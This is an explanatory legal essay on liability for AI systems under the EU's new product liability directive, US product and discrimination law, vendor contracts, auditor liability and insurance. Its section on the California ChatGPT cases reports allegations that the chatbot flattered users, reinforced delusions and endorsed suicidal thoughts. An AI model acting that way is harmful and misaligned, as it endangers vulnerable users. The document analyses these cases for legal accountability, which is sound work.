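A manufacturer that tested its product carefully and fixed every fault it found can still be strictly liable for one it missed, because strict liability depends on the product's condition, not the manufacturer's conduct. The usual justification is that some accidents will happen however careful everyone is, and that the manufacturer can spread their cost across all its customers while an injured person can't.

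Many cases of liability without fault still depend on records, because the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. The manufacturer may also escape liability if the defect arose after the product was put on the market.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, as well as mere information, such as the contents of an e-book.

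Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, taking account of the product's design, instructions, foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning, as well as the needs of its users. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer gains little by listing every conceivable side effect. The release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

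### When and where the directive applies

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, so no court has applied it yet. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But if the manufacturer substantially modifies one through a software update, it counts as new. A dated list of versions and changes may therefore determine which law applies.

Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. According to the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Sweden had published drafts, and some may have passed laws since. Delay hurts claimants, because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in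 line with the directive as far as possible, but they may be unable to apply a presumption that national law lacks.

### What a court can order and presume

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The court can also make the manufacturer present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful if a log contains millions of lines of machine data. The manufacturer can ask for the claimant's evidence too.

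Under the directive's preamble, courts are to protect legal professional privilege. European claimants could therefore face the same obstacle as the applicants in the Workday case if lawyers directed a company's tests.

Article 10 lists the situations in which the court presumes part of the claim. The manufacturer can rebut every one of these presumptions.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Records that may matter |
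|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect | The court's order and a list of what the manufacturer holds |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Technical documentation and test results |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | The log of the event |
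| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | Reports of similar incidents |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whatever was too difficult to prove | Incident rates and comparisons of versions |

To rely on the last row, a claimant in an AI case doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes her case difficult. She still has to show that a defect is likely, and the lawmakers wrote in the preamble that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. Jones Day warns that manufacturers of complex products will have to prove those products safe before anyone proves a defect, and reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as a reversal in practice. Both views overstate what the text does, but the directive does not define "likely" or "excessive difficulties", so a lot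 depends on national judges.

Sweden's draft would require the claimant to seek disclosure before using the last row of the table, while Finland's would not require a request, though making one could strengthen her case.

### An injury from an AI-controlled insulin pump

Suppose a manufacturer begins selling an AI-controlled insulin pump in the EU in October 2028. The pump's software reads the patient's blood sugar from a sensor every five minutes and sets the dose. At the start of January 2029, the manufacturer sends an update to all 10,000 pumps in use. One night in March, a patient's blood sugar drops so low that she has a seizure, falls out of bed and breaks her hip. She blames the pump. The manufacturer suspects that she entered a large meal into the pump and then went to sleep without eating it. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the pump's log and its own tests of the update.

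A complete log could win the case for either side. It might show that the patient's blood sugar was normal at 2:10 a.m., that she had entered no meal, and that the pump delivered six units of insulin anyway. This would be strong evidence of a defect and perhaps an obvious malfunction. If an expert runs the old software on the same readings and it delivers no insulin, the defect arose with the update. Dangerously low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court would presume the causal link. The manufacturer's thorough testing of the update in December would make no difference.

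The log might instead show that she entered a large meal at 2:05 a.m. and the pump gave the right dose for it. She could still argue that a safe pump would have asked her to confirm a meal at that hour, since the court must consider foreseeable mistakes. But her case would be much weaker, and the court could reduce her compensation if she was at fault.

The effect of a **partial log** depends on why the rest is missing. Suppose the log contains the doses but no sensor readings between 1 and 3 a.m. If the manufacturer has those readings on a server and withholds them, the court presumes a defect. If the readings no longer exist, the manufacturer has not failed to disclose them, because they are not at its disposal. The directive has no rule for evidence that a company destroyed before the lawsuit, though national law may have one. If the pump was never able to record the readings, the patient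 may be able to rely on the presumption that applies when a product breaches a safety requirement.

The gap also makes her case harder to prove, which may help her show excessive difficulty. She would then need other evidence that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer's incident reports could supply it. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 patients had a severe overnight fall in blood sugar in the two months before the update, and 40 did in the two months after it. If nothing else changed, about 30 of the 40 would not have happened without the update. The chance that the update caused any particular one of them is therefore about

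$$\frac{40 - 10}{40} = 75\%$$

National courts often require a high degree of probability, and 75% may fall short of that, but it should be enough to show that a defect in the update was a likely cause. The manufacturer could reply that publicity about the update made patients more willing to report incidents, in which case hospital admissions would be a better measure than reports.

Refusing to disclose is the riskiest choice for the manufacturer. If it withholds both the log and the tests, the court presumes that the pump was defective. This presumption requires no proof of intent, unlike the harshest US penalties for losing electronic records.

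The patient must still establish causation, because non-disclosure raises a presumption only of a defect. The court can presume the causal link if her injury is typical of "the defect in question", but the defect may be unknown. A judge would probably use the defect she alleged, a tendency to give too much insulin, although the text does not specify this. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions, but it would probably need the evidence it withheld to do so.

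If another patient has proved that the January update was defective, this patient may not need to prove it again. The preamble allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This rule seems well suited to software, since all 10,000 pumps received the same update. She would still have to connect the defect to her own fall.

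Keeping the logs beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum can also protect the manufacturer, because the record of the meal the patient entered could be its best defence if she sues. She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

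### Which breaches of the AI Act count

A breach of the law raises a presumption of defect only if the requirement is mandatory, concerns product safety and aims to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Failing to meet a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore not enough. A breach of a cybersecurity rule probably wouldn't help the patient if nobody had tampered with her pump.

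Which duties in the AI Act meet these conditions is open to dispute. The requirements for accuracy and robustness most plausibly do, because they concern the system itself and exist partly to protect people's health. Duties about the company's conduct are less likely to qualify. If the manufacturer reported an earlier incident three weeks late, it broke the law, but its pump may still have met every technical requirement.

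A broader reading can be defended because the AI Act regulates high-risk systems much as other EU laws regulate machinery, and because a late report can leave a dangerous product in use. The narrower reading fits the directive's wording better, since Article 10 refers to a *product* that does not comply. A hospital's breach of its own duties as a deployer is even harder to describe as a fault in the product.

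Logging is a borderline case. The preamble lists the lack of a legally required logging function as an example of a breach that raises the presumption. A manufacturer could still argue that the duty to include a log does not aim to prevent injuries, because a log doesn't stop a pump from giving too much insulin. A preamble can't override the articles, but a court would probably follow such a specific example. The example does not clearly cover a manufacturer that later deleted readings the pump had recorded properly.

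The AI Act's requirements for medical devices apply from August 2, 2028, nearly 20 months after the directive takes effect. Someone injured by a device that reached the market between those dates will have to rely on other safety rules, such as the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

### Exemptions that depend on records

Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it can prove one of several facts, for example that the defect resulted from complying with the law. Audit records matter most for two of these exemptions.

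A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. A clean test from that time is useful evidence. But the exemption does not cover defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. The pump's manufacturer therefore can't use a clean test from October to avoid liability for a defect caused by the January update.

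The development risk defence applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what this manufacturer knew. The defence would fail if a published method would have revealed the fault, even if the manufacturer's engineers had tried the update on 500 simulated patients and found nothing wrong. The manufacturer's test records could also easily defeat the defence, since one engineer's note about unexpected doses would show that the problem was discoverable. If the manufacturer can still update the product, later discoveries may count too.

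Countries may choose not to allow this defence. Jones Day reports that Finland's draft leaves it out, while Germany and Sweden propose to keep it.

### Why most hiring discrimination falls outside the directive

The European Union limited compensation under the directive to natural persons and to certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
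- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

According to the directive's preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses should not by themselves create liability under it. The applicant whom version 2.2 of the résumé ranker kept off the first page therefore can't use the directive to claim for the lost chance of a job. Even if the rejection led to a medically recognised illness, she would have to show that the ranker was unsafe, not merely unfair.

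A rejected job applicant could sue under EU equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. She may struggle to get those facts. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to provide any information could count as evidence of discrimination.

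The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped her. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's proven fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault still depend largely on each country's own law.

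### The ChatGPT cases in California

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and California has the largest group of cases about a chatbot. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in a proceeding known as JCCP 5431 (order reproduced in San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The request for coordination covered the first eight cases, all concerning GPT-4o. Five involve deaths, including those of two teenagers. The plaintiffs allege several design defects: a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, a tendency to flatter and agree with users (sycophancy),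 a design that prolongs conversations, and constant availability that can displace human relationships. They also allege that OpenAI did too little safety testing and failed to warn users. They claim both strict liability and negligence.

One dispute in such cases is whether a chatbot is a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) points out that if it is, a well-developed body of law applies, which some people consider highly punitive. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

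The EU directive treats software as a product but leaves open whether harmful words can make it defective. In *KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed harmful health advice. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are also mere information. The claimant's best reply would be that the defect is in the software, which keeps producing dangerous answers.

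OpenAI's internal tests could affect the strict liability claims about both GPT-4o's design and its warnings. In California, plaintiffs can prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A test comparing GPT-4o with a less sycophantic version could show what drawbacks a safer design would have had. What the company knew also matters to the claims about warnings, because plaintiffs must show that the risk was known or knowable, even though they don't have to prove carelessness.

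A commentator quoted by eDiscovery Today (2026) calls discovery "the real battleground" and expects the plaintiffs to seek safety evaluations, product plans and records of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Some of the history is already public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too sycophantic. The company later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but its other tests looked good and none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. This is useful evidence that the risk was knowable, but much weaker evidence about the versions people used for months afterwards, so the plaintiffs need the test records for those versions too.

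Causation will probably be the hardest part to prove. eDiscovery Today warns that tracing a particular response to a specific design flaw can be difficult. The transcripts show exactly what ChatGPT wrote, which is better evidence of what a product did than most injured consumers have. An expert with access to the original version, instructions and stored memories could rerun a conversation with a less sycophantic model. Safer answers would help connect the design to the original response, but they wouldn't show that the person would have survived if they had received them.

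Plaintiffs in four of the first eight cases also allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. In California, breaking a safety statute can raise a presumption of negligence. The EU rule on mandatory safety requirements is similar, but the court presumes a defect instead of negligence.

The litigation is still at an early stage. Judge Murphy's order paused the cases until a coordination judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, and it lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October and expected them to join the coordinated cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their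 Fight* (2026) reported on December 1 that the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases for trial would require terabytes of records and testimony from at least 20 company employees and 15 experts. A federal case could produce a ruling sooner. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg claims strict liability and negligence over his suicide. A related state case concerns his killing of his mother. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause the federal case because he doubted the state proceedings would resolve all of its issues.

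## Dividing responsibility among vendor, deployer, auditor and insurer

A rejected applicant may be able to sue both the employer and the vendor, but no single company holds all the evidence about her application. In the résumé case, that evidence is in four places.

| Holder | Records | What they can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its version history and development tests | How this employer's settings affected its applicants |
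| Employer | Settings, recruiters' actions and hiring outcomes | Why the model gave an applicant a low score |
| Auditor | Working papers from the spring audit of version 2.1 | Anything about version 2.2 |
| Insurer | The employer's application for cover and its reports of claims | Whether the employer's statements were true |

The employer and the vendor each have a reason to blame the other. The employer knows that version 2.2 kept the applicant off the first page, but only the vendor can inspect the model to find out how many points she lost for her career gap.

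### Why the vendor's tests may not help the employer

When an applicant sues an employer, the vendor may withhold its tests as privileged, as Workday did. If the vendor hands them over, the tests may cover an older version of the tool, a different cut-off or another company's applicants, and the employer will probably need a witness from the vendor to explain them.

Vendors sometimes warn customers about the limits of their bias analyses. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* presents the consultancy Secretariat's analysis of data from Workday's own use of the tool. Workday adds that the page is "not intended to satisfy any customer-specific legal or regulatory obligation". That limit is fair because a software company's applicants differ from people applying to answer phones for a retailer, so the retailer has to test the tool on its own applicants.

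### When a vendor is the employer's agent

Federal discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and a software vendor doesn't employ its customers' applicants. Workday made this argument when Derek Mobley sued it. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

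In July 2024, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as deciding which candidates get an interview, regardless of whether a person or a program does the work.

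In Mobley v. Workday, the judge contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's agent, because the software took no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

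Judge Lin also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. The employers using it would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know about the screening, and without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for it.

At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling establishes only that Mobley's theory is legally possible. Judge Lin dismissed the claim that treated Workday as an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that it found candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. A vendor's bad test result therefore doesn't prove intent by itself. She allowed Mobley to ask to revive the intentional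 discrimination claims if discovery produced evidence of intent.

Applicants can also sue under California law. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable for discrimination when it carries out regulated activities on an employer's behalf. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that Workday must also face claims under California law. The judge relied on the location of Workday's headquarters, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

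An employer remains liable for a function it delegates, so treating the vendor as its agent gives the employer little protection and gives the applicant a second company to sue. If a résumé screener penalizes career gaps because of the vendor's model, the vendor looks like an agent. If the employer instead enters a rule rejecting everyone with a gap of more than a year, the vendor is closer to a maker of spreadsheet software. A tool that learns from an employer's past hiring is harder to classify, because the vendor wrote the software but the employer supplied the preferences.

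### Which employers switched the features on

Judge Lin used the spreadsheet comparison again in May 2025, when she let Mobley notify other people aged forty and over that they could join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits this group, called a collective, to people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened with a result other than a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the application automatically. The collective excludes people whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen.

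Employers can turn Workday's AI features on or off, and a rejected applicant cannot tell whether they were on. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled the features. Two months later, according to Strydom, the court told the parties to agree on a timetable for Workday to produce its list of customers that had enabled the HiredScore features.

A list of customers doesn't show which applicants the tool scored. The employer in the résumé case would appear on such a list for 2026, but it suspended the ranking on August 5, so the tool never ranked a person who applied and was rejected on August 10. To prove that, the employer needs a dated record for each vacancy showing which features were on, what thresholds applied, and who changed them and why. Workday's setup guide for HiredScore has separate steps for data retention, data export and Fetch, a feature that finds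 past applicants for new vacancies. An employer could log its choices at each step.

Those records also matter to the applicants' request for a class action, which BIN 1230 reported in September in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed both that request and the age collective in its November filings. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that a court could assess agency only one job at a time.

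Workday also points out that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Most job applications fail, so a list of failures would look much the same whether or not the tool was biased. It would be better to compare the shares of older and younger applicants who advanced at each kind of employer, but if Workday is right, the parties lack the age data to do so.

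These are Workday's arguments, and Judge Lin won't rule on them until after the hearing on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate or that it actually acted as anyone's agent. If Judge Lin accepts that agency depends on the job, each applicant may have to prove separately which features were on when they applied, and employers' records of their settings will matter even more.

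### Contract terms that govern evidence

An employer has the most bargaining power over the vendor's records before it signs the contract. Six terms matter most.

| Term | What to ask for | Effect in the résumé case |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Permission for the employer's auditor to test each version and see the vendor's own tests | The spring auditor might have seen the training data |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' written notice of a new version, with a list of changes and the option to stay on the old one | The employer could have tested version 2.2 before it went live |
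| Log access | A regular copy of the employer's own entries in a readable format | The employer could answer the September complaint without the vendor |
| Retention | A working copy of each version for as long as an applicant could sue | An expert could still run version 2.2 |
| Cooperation | Preservation on request, answers by a deadline and a witness if the case goes to trial | Somebody could explain the penalty for career gaps |
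| Indemnity | Payment of losses that the vendor's model causes | The vendor might pay part of a judgment |

Vendors can reasonably object to unlimited audit rights. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and it would struggle to host an auditor from each. A vendor could instead commission one independent audit, give every customer the full report and let each customer test its own settings. Public bodies in Europe can draft their contracts from the EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, which include a right to audit the supplier.

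The terms on retention and cooperation should continue to apply after the contract ends. An employer unhappy with version 2.2 may well change vendors before anyone sues, and the old vendor would then have little commercial reason to help.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, but the contract's other terms can leave most of those losses uncovered. Suppose the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, which are $60,000, and the employer loses $800,000. The vendor would pay less than a tenth of the loss. If the indemnity also excludes losses caused by settings the employer changed, the employer will need its settings log to show that its changes didn't cause the loss before it can collect anything.

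### Colorado's limits on shifting liability

The Colorado General Assembly restricted these promises in Senate Bill 26-189. A court hearing a claim under the state's discrimination laws must divide liability between the vendor and the deployer according to their relative fault. The vendor is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised, configured or agreed to, and the tool materially influenced the decision.

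Suppose a Colorado applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 60% at fault and the employer 40%. Normally the vendor would owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant collects only $40,000, unless existing law makes the two companies jointly and severally liable, which would let her collect the full amount from either. Injured people have more protection under the EU's product liability directive. It makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, and they cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person.

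The Colorado law also voids a contract term that protects a vendor or deployer from liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. The employer therefore can't use a contract to make the vendor pay the employer's 40% share. The vendor can still, it seems, promise to reimburse the employer for any part of the vendor's 60% that the employer pays, although the wording leaves room for argument. A deployer may still indemnify a vendor for a use the vendor never intended, if the vendor made the disclosures the law requires.

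Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* describes these rules too broadly when it says that the law rules out joint and several liability and voids indemnification clauses. The statute creates no new joint and several liability but keeps whatever existing law permits, and it leaves most other contract terms alone. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* more usefully advises defining the tool's permitted uses clearly in the contract. If the vendor's documents cover only customer-support jobs and the employer uses the tool to hire drivers, the employer may bear all the fault.

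Records will strongly influence the percentage of fault assigned to each party. The vendor must tell each deployer within a reasonable time about any update that it knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's output. Public release notes are enough only if the vendor also tells each deployer directly that they have been published. An update that penalized career gaps more heavily would probably count, so a vendor that did not disclose it could expect a larger share of the fault. An employer that received the notice but then set aside an alert would strengthen the vendor's case.

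Goodwin expects the limits on indemnities to encourage both sides to test, because neither can pass its own share to the other. This is plausible, but the law still lets companies insure against that share, so the incentive depends partly on whether insurers charge more for untested tools.

### What one assurance letter leaves out

Employers often rely on an audit that the vendor commissioned. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* includes a letter of July 17, 2025 from the auditor BABL AI to Harver, which sells the assessment. Candidates play a set of games, and the software recommends some candidates to recruiters. BABL used the method of Lam and colleagues and passed Harver in every section, with some limits.

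| What BABL states | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Harver did the testing; BABL inspected documents and data samples, interviewed staff and observed some of the analysis | Whether an independent test would give the same result |
| The test used the default setting, which recommends candidates above the 50th percentile | The results for an employer that changed the setting |
| The test covered race, ethnicity and gender | The results by age, disability or any other trait |
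| The audit addresses only New York City's law and does not decide whether that law covers the tool | Whether an employer complies with other laws |

The calculations also omit 331,177 applicants whose gender or race was unknown. The figures in the letter add up to 474,711 applicants, so Harver knew the race of only about a third. Among that third, Asian applicants had the lowest impact ratio, 0.91. Suppose the applicants of unknown race had the same racial mix, but the software recommended 43% of the Asian applicants among them instead of 54%. With the other groups' rates unchanged, the ratio for all Asian applicants would have been 0.79. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the audit could not have detected it.

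BABL writes that it did not certify the model as "bias-free", but pymetrics tells customers in the covering summary that the audit ensures its tools are "fair and unbiased". An employer that repeated the summary in court would have to explain why the auditor had declined to make that claim.

### When an auditor is liable

An auditor can be liable to its client for breaking the contract or for careless work that causes a loss. Carelessness is hard to prove because, as BABL acknowledges in its letter, there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. A court would probably look at the standards the auditor said it followed and at its working papers. Lam and colleagues warn that the lack of standard practices may itself expose auditors to liability for false assurance.

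If the client lied to the auditor, the auditor may have a defence. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court refused to let companies recover from outside advisers, including an auditor, for frauds in which the companies' own executives had taken part. A vendor that deliberately gave its auditor a flattering sample would face the same defence if it sued the auditor.

Other people who rely on the report have a harder task. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, at about $1 million. The company was insolvent. The accountants had supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money and lost it.

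In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for negligence. Otherwise, he wrote, a careless mistake could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he sent the fraud claim back for a new trial, because an auditor who certifies something without genuinely believing it can be liable even to people it has no contract with, and gross negligence can be evidence that it lacked that belief. An AI auditor that declared a tool fair after testing made-up scores would be vulnerable to a fraud claim.

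Courts later disagreed about how far to relax the rule on negligence.

| Case | Who can sue the auditor for negligence, apart from the client | An employer that relied on a letter addressed to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (New York, 1985) | A known party relying on the report for a known purpose, if the auditor's conduct shows that it understood this | Probably not, unless the auditor dealt with the employer |
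| *Bily v. Arthur Young* (California, 1992) | A limited group whom the auditor intended to influence in a particular kind of transaction | Possibly, if the auditor knew the vendor would give the letter to customers for this purpose |
| *Rosenblum v. Adler* (New Jersey, 1983; the state later restricted it by statute) | Anyone who foreseeably received the report from the client for a proper business purpose and relied on it | Probably |

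California's rule fits bias audits best. An auditor that writes a report for New York City's law knows the vendor's customers need it, and those customers are a much narrower group than everyone who might lend to a rubber importer. But an employer couldn't reasonably rely on BABL's letter to show that the tool treats older people fairly, because the letter excludes age.

A rejected applicant is unlikely to have a claim against the auditor under any of these rules, because she didn't rely on the report and probably never saw it. The auditor isn't the employer's agent in Judge Lin's sense either, since it doesn't choose whom to interview.

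Courts are more willing to hold certifiers liable for physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. An auditor who certified the AI-controlled insulin pump would therefore take a bigger legal risk than one who certified the résumé ranker. In *Schmitt* (2017), a case about defective breast implants, the EU's Court of Justice held that a certification body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, but must act if it has evidence that a device might not comply. Whether the body is liable to patients depends on national law.

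### What insurers exclude and ask for

Employers usually insure against discrimination claims through employment practices liability policies. Vendors rely more on errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional services. Many older policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover AI-related claims depends on their general wording. Insurers have started adding explicit exclusions for AI.

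Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions apply to systems that create content or responses, such as text and images. A ranker that only scores candidates might fall outside that definition, while one that uses a language model to write comments on each candidate probably wouldn't. The exclusions matter less to the employer, because general liability policies already commonly exclude discrimination claims by job applicants.

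The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for claims arising from almost any use, development or deployment of AI. An errors and omissions policy with that wording would cover little for a vendor whose main product is an AI ranker.

Other insurers sell AI-specific cover and want test results first. Armilla, which began offering AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the model's performance later falls well below the level first measured. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires independent testing and regular retests. A buyer should check how the policy measures performance. Version 2.2 could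 have read résumés as accurately as version 2.1 while ranking group B much lower, and a policy that measured only accuracy would not have paid.

An employer also has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had allegedly overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. If the employer in the résumé case told its insurer that it audits every new version, it could lose the policy because of the manager's waiver for version 2.2. The job applicant's lawyer might also obtain the insurance form in discovery and compare it with the audit trail.

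An employer can also lose cover by reporting a claim too late. Employment practices policies usually cover a claim only if someone makes it, and the employer reports it, during the policy period or shortly afterwards. Suppose the policy ends on September 30. If the September complaint counts as a claim and HR doesn't report it until the applicant sues the following spring, the old insurer may say the report came too late, and the new one may refuse to cover a dispute the employer already knew about.
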